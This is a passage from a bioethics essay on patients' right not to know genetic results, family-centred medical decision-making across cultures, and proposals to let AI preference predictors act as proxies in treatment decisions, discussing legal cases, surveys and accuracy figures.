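The exception for the patient's own good is surprising, because a right to refuse information seems meant mainly to protect patients from doctors who think they know better. The exception also makes the right most secure where the information is least useful. The man at risk of Huntington's has a strong claim to be left alone as long as doctors can do nothing for him. If they found a treatment that worked only before symptoms began, a state could use the exception to let them tell him against his wishes, though he might well change his mind and want to know.

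### Whether ignorance can be an autonomous choice

Supporters of the right usually defend it as part of autonomy. In *The Right to Genetic Ignorance Confirmed* (1999), Tuija Takala says people obviously have a right to genetic knowledge about themselves. She argues that liberal societies should also accept a right to remain ignorant, unless this would cause grave harm to others. Roberto Andorno imagines a man who joins a study of mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease and declines the researchers' offer to tell him his result. Andorno thinks this refusal can itself be autonomous.

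Critics reply that autonomous choices need information, so refusing information cannot be an exercise of autonomy. David Ost draws on Mill's example of a traveller about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill thought a bystander could seize the traveller to warn him, because he "does not desire to fall into the river", but had to let him cross if he still wanted to. Ost concludes that Mill's kind of liberty covers foolish decisions but not uninformed ones. Rosamond Rhodes argues that someone who chooses ignorance leaves his future to chance. She says that if autonomy gives him the right to determine his own course, it cannot also give him a right not to determine it.

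In *Ignorance information and autonomy*, Harris and Keywood (2001) likewise hold that a person who lacks crucial information cannot govern himself. They think people have a better claim to a right to refuse decisions others try to impose on them. This matters if the man refuses his result but expects his doctor or his wife to plan around it, since he is then asking them to know the result and make the choices for him. Savulescu had earlier written, with a co-author, that choosing how one's life should go "requires holding true beliefs".

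With Davies, he now separates two kinds of decision that the critics tend to treat as one. The first is whether to hear the result. The man can make this decision well informed, because he can learn what Huntington's does, what his risk is and what he would give up by not knowing. If he declines the result, he will make later decisions about children, work and savings with less information than he could have had. So the man can autonomously decide to make some of his later decisions less autonomous.

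Rhodes could reply, as Garnett did about people who choose to defer, that an autonomous choice does not fully make up for the autonomy it gives away. But Garnett was worried about people who live under someone else's rule. Leaving his test result unread does not put the man under anyone's rule, and reading it would not change whether he has the gene. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, similarly argues that declining a genetic test need not undermine a person's authorship of his own life, which she considers a key part of autonomous decision making.

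Mill's bridge example also helps the critics less than it first appears to. Davies and Savulescu point out that the bystander may seize the traveller because he can safely assume the traveller would rather be grabbed than fall. A doctor cannot assume that the man would rather know about Huntington's than have children without knowing. There is also no later chance to warn the traveller, whereas the man can take the test next year.

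They then consider a version of the example that counts against their own view. Suppose the traveller knows that the bridge is rickety, and an engineer who has tested it offers to tell him whether it will hold his weight. It would be bizarre to refuse, unless he would cross whatever the answer was, perhaps because the love of his life is on the other side. They conclude that refusing certainty requires a good reason, and that if the reason is fear, others should try to address the fear first. But the traveller can stay off the bridge if the engineer says it will break, whereas the man can't escape the gene if he has it. The result still matters to his plans, because he can change how he lives, but refusing it seems much less bizarre in his case.

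### Whether the objection proves too much

Davies and Savulescu compare Joe, who refuses a test for the Huntington's gene today, with Elizabeth, who lived in the late nineteenth century, when no such test existed. Neither knows whether they have the gene. If not knowing takes away Joe's autonomy, it seems to take away Elizabeth's too, along with that of everyone else who lived before the test.

Rhodes can avoid this conclusion because she requires only information that a person can get with reasonable effort, and Elizabeth could not have got the information she lacked. But then Joe may know everything Elizabeth knew, and far more, and still lack the autonomy she had. Every new medical test would make autonomy harder to achieve, since it would add to the information people need.

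A critic might answer that Joe is at fault because he turns away from a fact, which Elizabeth never did. This has some force, since people do blame a man who refuses to open his bank statements more than one whose bank never sends them. But the criticism is now about how Joe uses his ability to govern himself, not whether he has it. Davies and Savulescu treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Joe is less autonomous than he could have been, but he may still know enough to run his life. Even if he has a duty to govern himself, it can hardly require him to be as autonomous as possible, because he would then have to spend his life collecting information at the expense of everything else he values.

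Davies has also argued that a patient can be obliged to know about his health and still have a right that doctors not tell him against his wishes. So, as with making patients decide, even if the critics are right that Joe should take the test, a doctor could still wrong him by telling him the result uninvited.

If autonomy comes in degrees, however, its defenders cannot claim an unlimited right not to know either. Davies and Savulescu imagine a patient who hears that "something has come up" in her results and immediately refuses to hear more. She could be refusing almost any kind of news, so they do not think she has made even a minimally informed decision. As with a waiver before surgery, she needs to know at least what kind of information she is refusing.

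Asking a patient whether she wants to know about a particular disease can give the diagnosis away, because a doctor has no reason to ask unless he suspects it. He might list several possible causes of her symptoms and ask which she would rather not hear about, but if she names only one and he then tells her nothing, she will guess that she has it. Doctors can avoid this problem more easily when they make the same offer to everyone. For example, they can offer screening for Down's syndrome to all pregnant women, so the offer reveals nothing about any of them.

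One could still defend an absolute right not to know as protection against domination by doctors. Davies and Savulescu take this argument seriously but think it is too cautious. If doctors could not ask a question that might reveal something, they would struggle to do their jobs, and patients who did want information would suffer.

### A daughter who was not told

A person's genetic information is also about their relatives. The case of *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust*, summarised in *ABC v St George's Healthcare Trust and Ors* (McMillan, 2020), began in 2007, when a man in England killed his wife. A court found him guilty of manslaughter by diminished responsibility and sent him to a psychiatric hospital, which offered family therapy. His doctors soon suspected Huntington's disease. In 2009 his daughter, known as ABC, became pregnant. He refused to let the doctors tell her about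 his illness because he was worried that she would end the pregnancy, according to *Professional duties are now considered legal duties of care within genomic medicine* (Middleton, Patch and colleagues, 2020).

By the time doctors confirmed her father's diagnosis, she was more than 24 weeks pregnant, past the usual legal limit for an abortion. One of his doctors told her about it in 2010, in breach of his confidentiality, and she tested positive in 2013. She sued three NHS trusts, arguing that she would have been tested and had an abortion if they had told her in time. A judge threw out her claim in 2015, the Court of Appeal revived it in 2017, and the High Court decided it in 2020.

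Mrs Justice Yip held that the trust treating the father had a close enough relationship with ABC to owe her a legal duty. The trust had to weigh her interest in knowing her genetic risk against her father's interest in confidentiality and the public's interest in keeping medical information private. But ABC lost her claim for two reasons. Medical experts disagreed about whether the doctors should have told her, and the judge found that a responsible body of opinion supported not telling her. ABC had also not proved that she would have ended the pregnancy if told.

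The judgment did not create a general duty to warn relatives. McMillan thinks courts will rarely find that doctors have breached the duty it did create, because that duty leaves them so much discretion. Middleton and colleagues stress that doctors must also act on the result of their weighing, so if they conclude that a relative's need to know outweighs the patient's objection, they have to tell the relative. They should record their reasons and arrange genetic counselling for her.

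ABC's father was asserting a right to keep his diagnosis private, so the case limits the right not to know only indirectly. But ABC's interest in the information would have been just as strong if he had refused to hear the diagnosis himself. His doctors could then have tried to tell her without telling him, though he might have learned it from her face at the next visit. Refusing to know therefore gives a patient some control over what doctors tell him, but not over what they may tell other people.

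Relatives may not want to know either. Asking a patient's daughter whether she would like to hear about an inherited disease in her family already reveals most of the news. The judge strongly criticised the doctor who had inadvertently told ABC of her father's diagnosis, and thought such news called for sensitivity and follow-up. ABC's lawsuit shows that she would have wanted to know, but her father's doctors had no easy way to find this out at the time.

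Sometimes a person cannot learn their own genetic status without revealing a relative's. Suppose a woman whose father had Huntington's refuses the test, but her adult son wants it. If he tests positive, she almost certainly has the mutation too. Her right not to know would not let her stop him, because it is a claim on her own doctors, and he has a right to information about his own health. His doctors could protect her only by discussing with him how to keep the result from her.

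### Findings that nobody was looking for

Doctors who read a patient's whole genome to explain one illness can also find signs of others. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), the professional body for American medical geneticists, recommended that laboratories search for some of these whenever they sequenced a patient's genome. According to ACMG's *Incidental Findings in Clinical Genomics*, the search covered 57 genes linked to 24 disorders, such as inherited cancers, for which early action was likely to prevent serious illness or death. It did not cover Huntington's disease. Doctors were to discuss possible additional findings with patients beforehand, but patients could not opt out of the laboratory's report.

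The College argued that the duty to prevent harm outweighed patients' wishes not to know, and thought that doctors could not realistically counsel every patient about dozens of unrelated disorders. A patient who objected could refuse sequencing altogether, but this was a harsh choice if she needed it to find out why she was ill.

After surveying its members and consulting others for a year, the College changed its position in March 2014. *Recent Activities of The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics* (2014) reports that the board still considered the findings "of great value" to families but recommended that patients have a chance to opt out of the analysis. Patients would make this choice when their sample was sent to the laboratory, before anyone had seen the results.

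Asking before the analysis avoids much of the difficulty that Davies and Savulescu describe. Every patient gets the same offer, so it reveals nothing about her own risk. If she opts out, the laboratory does not analyse those genes, and her doctor has no secret to keep. If doctors ask only after the analysis, the question itself may alarm her, and a doctor who knows that she has a high risk of a preventable cancer will find it very hard to say nothing.

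Some scholars still think patients' refusals should count for less. Berkman, in *Is There a Right Not to Know*, argues against a strong right and favours returning the most valuable genetic findings by default. Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, thinks a wish not to know genomic information is better understood as a preference than as a right, and that doctors should weigh it alongside other considerations. More recently, *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know*, in the *Bond Law Review*, re-examined the right in international and Australian law and called for a balanced approach that respects personal choice.

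Whether the wish not to know is a right or a preference makes little difference for a man at risk of Huntington's, because his doctor has few medical reasons to override it. It matters more for a woman who carries a gene for a preventable cancer. The chance of saving her life could easily outweigh a preference, but to override a right, her doctor would need to show that her case falls under a recognised exception. The Oviedo Convention leaves each country to decide whether to create one. Either way, her doctor could ask her again whether she wants to know as treatments improve, provided he asks all his patients who opted out and not just those with a finding to report.

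## When families decide for a competent patient

In some countries, a family may hear a patient's diagnosis first and decide whether to tell him. This sometimes happens even when the patient is competent and nobody has asked whether he wants his family to decide. In England, by contrast, a hospital kept a father's Huntington's diagnosis from his daughter, known as ABC, because he had asked it to.

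### Who hears the news and who signs

The philosopher Ruiping Fan has defended family-centred decisions since the 1990s. *Truth Telling to the Patient* (Fan, 2000) describes how they usually work in East Asia. The doctor gives the diagnosis to a family representative, and the relatives decide whether to tell the patient, and how much, especially if he is likely to die. The representative arranges everything else with the doctor, so that the patient does not have to hear bad news from a stranger or sign a consent form. Some patients presumably guess the truth, and Fan lists how many do among the questions researchers still have to answer.

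Fan (2015), in *Informed Consent: Why Family-Oriented?*, discusses a Chinese case that Wenqing Zhao analysed. A wife hid her husband's cancer from him because he badly wanted to live and she feared the news would take away his courage. According to Zhao, most people in mainland China who heard the story admired her.

A 1998 Chinese law let doctors inform either the patient or the family. Chinese law now puts the patient first. Under Article 1219 of the Civil Code, doctors must explain the illness and treatment to the patient and, before surgery, must also explain the risks and alternatives and get the patient's express consent. They turn to close relatives only where this is "impossible or inappropriate", in the translation on the legal website China Justice Observer. China's *Physicians Law* (2021), in force since March 2022, repeats the rule. A doctor who breaks it risks a warning or, in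 serious cases, the loss of their licence.

The word "inappropriate" gives doctors a good deal of discretion. A doctor might think it inappropriate to tell a frightened man that he has cancer, and the article does not specify whether the patient's own wish not to hear would count. Zhang (2024), a legal scholar writing in Japanese, thinks China put informed consent into its Civil Code partly to show that it was keeping up with the rest of the world. Hospital practice has changed less than the law. Chen (2024), in *Ethical Concerns and Resolution in the Clinical Practice of Informed Consent*, finds that families still tend to give the consent and that the process is often a formality.

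In Japan, studies from the 1980s and early 1990s found that doctors rarely told cancer patients their diagnosis and usually told the family. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) cites similar findings from Spain, France and Eastern Europe. Japan's Medical Care Act now requires doctors to try to explain treatment properly and gain the understanding of the person receiving it. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that doctors who decide not to tell a patient he is dying must consider telling his family. The court thus assumed that doctors may sometimes keep the news from the patient.

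American doctors also used to withhold cancer diagnoses. Blackhall and colleagues report that 90% did not tell their patients in 1961, but by 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. Because this custom changed so much in eighteen years, it is a poor guide to what a whole people will always want.

### What people in the same group disagree about

Blackhall and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Each person was interviewed by someone from the same ethnic group. The interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer and asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer and whether the doctor should say that the patient would probably die. They then asked who should mainly decide whether to use machines that would prolong the patient's life a little.

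| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Patient should decide about the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% |

Most Korean Americans (57%) and many Mexican Americans (45%) thought the family should decide. At least 90% of every group wanted the doctor to tell the family, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether the patient should know too. Ethnicity predicted the answers better than education, income or age did.

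The respondents judged what should happen to an imaginary patient, and some might have wanted something else for themselves. They also had to name the patient, the family or the doctor as the main decision-maker, with no option for deciding together.

Opinions varied considerably within each group. Only 25% of Korean Americans over 80 thought the patient should hear the diagnosis, compared with 52% of younger ones. Among European Americans, 73% of Protestants wanted the patient to decide, compared with 59% of the others. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with English speakers were more likely to favour telling the patient the diagnosis (83% versus 60%), but no more likely to want the patient to decide. As in the surveys of patients who rely on doctors, wanting information and wanting control did not always go together.

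Surveys in China show a similar spread. In a 2010 survey of 4,000 hospital patients in ten Chinese cities, 52.8% said relatives should sign the consent form when the patient is fully conscious, and 39.5% said the patient should (Kong and Zhao 2013). Chen and Ma (2017) found that most patients preferred to share decisions with their families, and that city residents knew more about their rights than people elsewhere.

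Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Information, deliberation, and decisional control preferences for participation in medical decision-making*, surveyed 328 cancer patients at three hospitals in Guangzhou. About 73% had a strong preference for information and 74% for discussing treatment, but only 37% strongly wanted control over the decision. That share varied greatly with schooling, from 14% of patients who had only been to primary school to 66% of those with a university degree. The sample covered one city and three types of cancer, so the results support few general claims about Chinese patients. The study also excluded the patients whose wishes are hardest to learn, those whose families tended to keep their condition secret.

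Some patients object to any discussion of what could go wrong, even if it takes place with someone else. The physician Joseph Carrese and the anthropologist Lorna Rhodes interviewed 34 Navajo men and women, eight of whom provided biomedical care. According to the Catholic Health Association's *How Tribal Customs Affect Communication* (1995), many Navajo believe that thought and language shape reality, and that healing requires people to think and talk in "the Beauty Way". A surgeon who lists the risks of an operation may therefore seem to be helping to cause them. Telling the patient's daughter instead would not solve this, because someone would still have said the risks aloud.

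We can learn from 34 interviews why people hold a belief, but not how many people hold it. Native Americans are also less likely than white Americans to have a living will, but not necessarily because they hold this belief. *Testing a Culturally Tailored Advance Care Planning Intervention (MY WAY)* cites research with 270 Native people in the Northwest Plains, 93% of whom had never heard of a living will. At one Indian Health Service facility in New Mexico, only 20% of patients' charts contained the information about advance directives that federal law requires. Many of these patients had never been offered the chance to plan for their deaths, so they had not rejected it.

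### Fan's case for the family as decision-maker

Fan argues that the family has authority whether or not a particular patient prefers it. In *Self-determination vs. Family-determination* (1997), he contrasts two principles of autonomy. Under the Western principle, a competent patient has the final say, his own view of a good life guides the decision, and independence is valuable. Under the East Asian principle, the family has the final say, the decision should serve the patient's good as his culture understands it, and harmonious dependence among relatives is valuable. Fan calls the principles incommensurable, meaning that neither is a version of the other and no common standard ranks them.

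Fan draws on Confucian thought, in which a person is born into a family, grows up in it and cannot live apart from it, so one member's illness is the whole family's problem. In his 2015 essay, he adds that illness can leave a patient frustrated and confused, while relatives remember what the patient has always cared about. Fan doubts that making a choice alone is enough to make it autonomous if it clashes with everything the patient has lived for.

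That last argument is a good reason to include relatives in the discussion, since relatives who know a patient's commitments could protect what Enoch calls non-alienation by advising him. To show that the family should have the final say, Fan needs the stronger claim that the family is the unit that governs itself. Relatives' shared suffering doesn't establish this. A couple may both suffer if one of them takes a job abroad, but that doesn't settle who may accept the job.

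Fan's position also seems to have softened. In 2000 he gave the family final authority and left open whether it could refuse treatment without consulting a competent patient. By 2015 he held that the patient and family share authority. If they disagree, the doctor usually backs whichever side better protects the patient's medical interests. Unless the case is urgent, others must persuade the patient rather than coerce him. This is much closer to the veto patients have elsewhere, although it is odd for a theory of family authority to let the doctor settle the disagreement.

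The veto may do little to protect a patient who doesn't know what he could refuse. Fan gives the patient a right to the truth only when the doctor finds that the relatives don't care about the patient's best interests or are acting against them. A man with a loving family may therefore never learn that he has cancer, and he can hardly object to how it is treated.

Other Confucian scholars reject this kind of family authority. Yang and Feng (2008) appeal to the Confucian ideals of "harmony without sameness" and of each person putting the other first. They conclude that the family should take part in the decision, but that only a competent patient's own consent should be legally valid. Taiwan has moved in this direction. One contributor to Fan's 2015 book thought an individual model of consent had no chance of succeeding there, but *On Taiwan Patient Right to Autonomy Act* lists respect for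 patients' autonomy in medical decisions among the main aims of Taiwan's newer law.

### Deciding through the family

Relational autonomy offers a way to value the family's role without giving the family the final say. The term covers a group of views, many of them feminist, according to which self-government depends on relationships or partly consists of them. A patient may find out what she wants only by talking to her sister, and may see her decision as partly about her children's lives.

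In *Relational autonomy or undue pressure?*, the philosopher Anita Ho (2008) complains that clinicians often regard closely involved relatives with suspicion and sometimes presume that a patient who defers to her family is under pressure. She argues that involving the family, and considering its interests, can strengthen a patient's overall agency. She concludes that, unless there is abuse or neglect, clinicians should follow the patient's expressed wishes, including a wish to let her family decide.

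Ho and Fan would often give a doctor the same advice, since both would include the patient's relatives in the discussion. They differ when a patient listens to her family and still disagrees. Ho thinks her expressed wish still decides the matter, while Fan thinks the decision belongs to the whole family, including her.

They may also disagree about self-sacrifice. Fan cites Kyungsuk Choi, who reports that most elderly Koreans feel obliged to their children, and that those who refuse life-sustaining treatment are probably trying to save their children money. An adult son who feels bound to keep his mother alive might override her refusal out of love. Other contributors to Fan's book hold that a family may sometimes override a patient's wishes for her own benefit. On Ho's view, the mother's concern for her children is no reason to discount her refusal, because their future is one of the things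 she cares about. The doctor would still need to find out whether anyone had told her that her care cost too much.

### Pressure, dependence and doctors' guesses

Relatives nearly always influence a sick person, so influence alone cannot make a decision invalid. *She's Not Ready to Give Up Yet!* discusses a patient whose relative seemed to dominate her medical decisions. It argues that a relative who says "You can't give up now" usually leaves the patient free to decide otherwise. Credible threats and abuse are different, because they make disagreement dangerous. This distinction is sensible, but a doctor may find it hard to apply. A woman who depends on her husband for money and a home may know she could lose both by refusing him, even if he has never threatened her.

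Family authority is also riskier for people who have little power within the family, because it protects patients less when their relatives don't listen to them. Chen and Ma found that women in their survey relied more on their families than men did, and that farmers were especially dependent. In August 2017, a woman in labour in the Chinese city of Yulin repeatedly asked for a caesarean, did not get one, and jumped from the hospital building. Zhai (2025) describes a woman, M, whose death resulted indirectly from others ignoring her medical wishes, and warns that close relatives do not always act in a patient's best interests.

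Doctors can add to the danger by deferring to relatives over competent patients, as doctors in Singapore sometimes do. Menon, Entwistle and Campbell (2020), who discuss this practice, think relational autonomy can justify relatives and professionals in helping a patient decide, which is different from deciding for her.

Blackhall and colleagues warn that their survey results cannot predict any one person's attitude. If people's wishes for themselves matched their answers in the survey, a doctor who assumed that every elderly Korean American wanted the family to decide about life support would misjudge 43% of them, and one who assumed that every elderly European American wanted to decide alone would misjudge 35%.

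### Asking patients beforehand

Blackhall and colleagues suggest that doctors ask patients, rather than guess, whether they want to hear about their illness and take part in decisions or would prefer to leave this to their families. Like Sunstein, they point out that forcing independence on people can itself be paternalistic.

In *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect*, Tan and Neo (2026) use delegation to reconcile family consent with the standard Western principle of respect for autonomy. If a patient has expressly said she wants her family to decide, the family's consent carries out her decision. Tan and Neo cite a Singapore researcher who found that family-centred decisions did not seem to reduce patients' autonomy if doctors had formally asked patients how they wanted to decide, the patients had chosen the family, and the patients could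 still ask questions freely.

Tan and Neo weaken this safeguard by adding that respect for autonomy does not always oblige a doctor to reveal a diagnosis, even to a patient who asks for it. A doctor can easily defend a short delay to confirm a result. But if relatives can keep the diagnosis from a woman who now wants it, she can no longer take her decision back.

A critic on Fan's side would reject the whole procedure. Fan quotes the physician Ryan Nash, who says that asking a patient whether she prefers family consent is itself "the application of an individualistic system". Nash has a point, because the question treats the family's authority as something for her to give. It may also embarrass a mother who has never thought of her son's role as optional. But a woman who wants her family to decide only has to say one sentence she would rather not have said. Failing to ask a woman who wants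 to decide for herself is a much worse mistake, because she may lose the decision without knowing there was one.

As with the right not to know, doctors reveal nothing about a patient's condition if they ask everyone's preferences before any tests. A hospital could ask every new patient separately who should hear the results, who should talk to the doctors and who should make the decisions. If a patient fears that naming a harm may cause it, the doctor could ask only whom she would like with her and what she would like to talk about.

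### A mother who says "ask my son"

Suppose a 74-year-old widow comes to an English hospital with bleeding that might be caused by bowel cancer. She lives with her son, who has come with her and does most of the talking. When the surgeon asks how she would like to make decisions, she says, "Ask my son."

The surgeon does not yet know what she has handed over, so he sees her alone. He uses a professional interpreter if she needs one, because a son who interprets can change both the surgeon's questions and her answers. She explains that her husband used to deal with doctors and her son does it now. She wants her son to hear the results and choose the treatment, and she does not want to know whether she has cancer. But she wants to know what the surgeon will do to her and whether she will need a bag afterwards.

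She has now authorised her son to decide for her, within limits. The scan shows cancer, and the surgeon tells the son, who chooses an operation that will leave his mother with a permanent stoma bag. Under the British rules on waiver, she must still agree to the operation herself. So the surgeon tells her which operation her son has chosen, that it will leave her with the bag, and that it carries a risk of serious harm, then asks whether she accepts his choice. If she does, she has deferred to her son much as the breast cancer patient deferred to her surgeon. If she asks whether she can avoid the bag, the surgeon has to answer her, whatever her son has decided.

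Suppose instead that the son telephones the surgeon before the first appointment and asks the surgeon to speak only to him, because he says bad news would kill his mother. He may love her just as much as in the first version and choose the same operation, but she has not authorised him to decide. The surgeon can promise not to force the diagnosis on her, and then ask her what she wants. She might well agree to everything her son requested. Until she does, he can tell the surgeon useful things about her, but he has no power to decide for her.

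In a third, harder version, she is alone with the surgeon, says "ask my son" again and adds that it is his house. The surgeon could ask what would happen if she chose something her son disliked. If she says he would sulk for a week, this is ordinary family life. If she says he would make her leave, she is under a threat, and the surgeon should find out whether a social worker could help her live safely before relying on anything the son says. If she just shrugs, the surgeon could try something like Westlund's test for self-governing deference and see whether she can say in her own words why she leaves decisions to her son, though a shy woman might fail it for reasons unrelated to him.

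Fan could object that in all three versions the surgeon treats the son's authority as something his mother gave him, when he has it because he is her son. This would make no practical difference for most of her treatment, but it would matter if she said no on the morning of the operation and her son said yes. If she had delegated the decision to him, her refusal would be final. On Fan's account, the surgeon would decide which of them was medically right and, if it was the son, try to persuade her.

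The son also has to agree to decide. He may have assumed for years that his mother expected him to choose, though neither of them mentioned it, and he may be as frightened of the decision as she is. If he would rather not decide alone, the surgeon can recommend an operation to them both.

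## Choosing an AI that predicts your preferences as your proxy

A patient who wants someone else to decide may have no relative to ask, or may doubt that her relatives know her well enough. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites a systematic review in which relatives and other stand-ins misjudged a person's treatment preferences in about a third of hypothetical cases. Some bioethicists therefore want to give part of the job to a preference predictor, software that estimates which option a particular person would choose.

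Most of this literature is about patients who have lost capacity. Their doctors can't ask them, so somebody has to guess, and the usual standard, substituted judgement, is to choose what the patient would have chosen. The woman with breast cancer can still answer for herself. If she wants a predictor to pick her operation, she is asking software to guess preferences that her surgeon could try to learn by talking to her. Whether that makes sense depends partly on how accurate its guesses are.

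### From personal data to a prediction

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

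The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor for such cases in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and record facts such as their age, religion, health and general attitudes. They would then work out which facts go with which preferences. When a doctor entered the same facts about S, the predictor would return the probability that she would want the feeding to continue. If most young women from similar backgrounds would refuse it, the predictor would probably indicate that S would too.

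Rid and Wendler imagined three ways to use the prediction. It could inform a discussion between doctors and relatives, settle the matter unless a relative objected, or settle the matter unless there was compelling reason to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

Georg Starke and colleagues built the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data on its own. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports that they used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing, who had said whether they would want doctors to try to resuscitate them if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers trained one model on demographic facts, another on information hospitals are likely to have on record, and a third on richer information about each person's preferences.

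Earp and colleagues want to use a large language model, which learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers would then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller collection of text from one person's life, which might include emails, blog posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. Developers could give the health records more weight by training the model on them more often than on, say, the person's shopping history. Relatives could then ask the model what the person would want. In S's case, it might predict that she would want to continue the feeding even though most women like her would not.

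This personalised predictor was still a proposal in April 2026. Its designers said in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) that they were working on a detailed prototype but had not finished or formally tested one.

### Seventy-one right out of a hundred

Starke's models predicted the participants' answers with up to 70.6% accuracy. The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had served as the test. The score therefore measures predictions about people whose answers were not in the model's training data.

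All three models predicted the participants' preferences more accurately than the participants' own partners did. In the earlier research, relatives were right about roughly 67 people in 100. The best model would be right about four more, although those studies covered other people and other treatments.

Even with little information about a person, a model can predict their preferences better than their partner does. A program that predicted the most common answer for everyone would also be right quite often. How much Starke's best model improves on that depends on how evenly people are divided about resuscitation.

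| People in 100 who give the more common answer | Right by always guessing that answer | Right with the best model | Extra people the model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 71 | 21 |
| 60 | 60 | 71 | 11 |
| 70 | 70 | 71 | 1 |

Suppose a model correctly predicts whether people want resuscitation 70% of the time. It has learned a good deal about who wants what if opinion is evenly split, but almost nothing beyond the majority preference if 70% of people want resuscitation. Even then, it could be more accurate than patients' partners, because someone judging individual cases can easily do worse than someone who always predicts the majority choice. A patient considering a predictor should therefore ask how people's answers were divided as well as how often the predictor was right.

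She might also ask what kind of mistakes it makes. Doctors could resuscitate some of the 29 people against their wishes and let others die who wanted to live. The accuracy score gives both mistakes the same weight, but few patients would.

A much higher figure, 85%, comes from a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind. An AI interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. The researchers gave the transcripts to a language model and had it predict each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey. The participants answered the survey twice, two weeks apart, and did not always give the same answers. The 85% is the model's accuracy divided by the participants' consistency. For example, if people repeated 80 of every 100 answers, a score of 85% would mean that the model matched about 68.

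This is a fair way to score a simulation, since we can hardly expect it to match people better than they match themselves. But the 85% is not comparable to Starke's 70.6% or the two thirds for relatives, which are plain percentages of correct answers. Earp and colleagues make this kind of comparison when they write that 85% accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates. The survey's questions are also mostly about social attitudes, which may be easier or harder to predict than a decision about life support.

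Predicting what patients choose on average is also easier than predicting where one patient differs from the rest. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that language models in earlier work predicted average choices with about 70% accuracy, but that it was unclear how well they could predict an individual patient's choices.

### Four uses for someone who can still answer

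Suppose the woman with breast cancer has a program, trained on her messages and health records, that gives a 70% probability that she would choose to have the breast removed. It is unclear what this number means. If the program were predicting her actual answer to the surgeon, the most accurate prediction would be "you decide".

The philosopher Ben Schwan raised a similar problem about patients without capacity, asking whether a predictor should aim at the choice a person would make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favour the choice that fits her values. They think an unconscious patient should get intravenous drugs if she had refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles. A prediction about her values would also be more helpful to the woman with breast cancer. But researchers test predictors against people's stated preferences, and she has no preference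 to state. The published accuracy figures may therefore be least informative about the people who most want a predictor to choose for them.

The safest way for a patient to use the AI's prediction is as advice. She reads it, asks what it is based on and makes up her own mind. It might remind her that she once promised in a message never to leave her disabled brother alone for long, and she could then see why weeks of travelling to radiotherapy would be a problem. She can also ignore the prediction if it is based on something she no longer believes.

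She could use the predictor as a tie-breaker if she has thought about both operations and would accept either. A wrong prediction would do her little harm, but the predictor is better than a coin toss only if it detects a slight preference she has not noticed. If the result disappoints her, she has probably discovered that preference herself.

She might instead want the prediction to bind her now, so that the surgeon performs whichever operation the program selects without asking her again. Under the British guidance she would still have to agree to the named operation, so she would be following the program's advice rather than being bound by it. Even Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who designed the personalised predictor, would side with her if she objected on the morning of the operation. Their paper *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025) gives competent patients' current choices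 "clear priority".

A binding predictor would also fail to give many patients what they want from a surgeon. A patient who hands over a decision because she lacks medical knowledge gets none from a program that only imitates her own preferences. One who fears blame may feel worse if the operation goes badly, because the program is supposed to pick what she would have chosen herself. An exhausted patient would gain the most if software could reach her usual conclusions for her, but even she could probably answer two or three questions about what matters to her at home.

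The case is much stronger if she appoints a predictor to decide for her later, when nobody will be able to ask her, because she would be using her competence now to choose who or what should speak for her. *The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, discusses "roboagents", chatbots that patients authorise in an advance directive, a document that sets out what should happen if they lose capacity. A roboagent might be an AI companion that has learned a lot about the patient, or it might have no training on her values at all. Someone who appointed a chatbot without that training would be trusting its judgement, as she might trust a doctor's, and could not expect it to choose as she would have.

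The essay raises problems of bias, consent, family trust and the well-being of doctors, and calls for legal clarity about the status of AI proxies. Until lawmakers or courts settle that status, a patient who names an AI as her proxy can't count on a hospital to follow its decisions. She could reduce the risk by appointing a person and instructing them to consult the AI. She could also borrow from Rid and Wendler and state whether the AI's prediction should only inform that person or should be followed unless they object.

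### Fifteen people train a proxy

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in Singapore where 15 competent people aged 40 and over tried out such an agent. Most had personal or family experience of serious illness, and six could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them.

Each participant told the system which daily activities mattered to them, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. The researchers put these answers into the instructions for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, without fine-tuning it. The participants then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. In each one, they first said whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the system's recommendation and its reasons.

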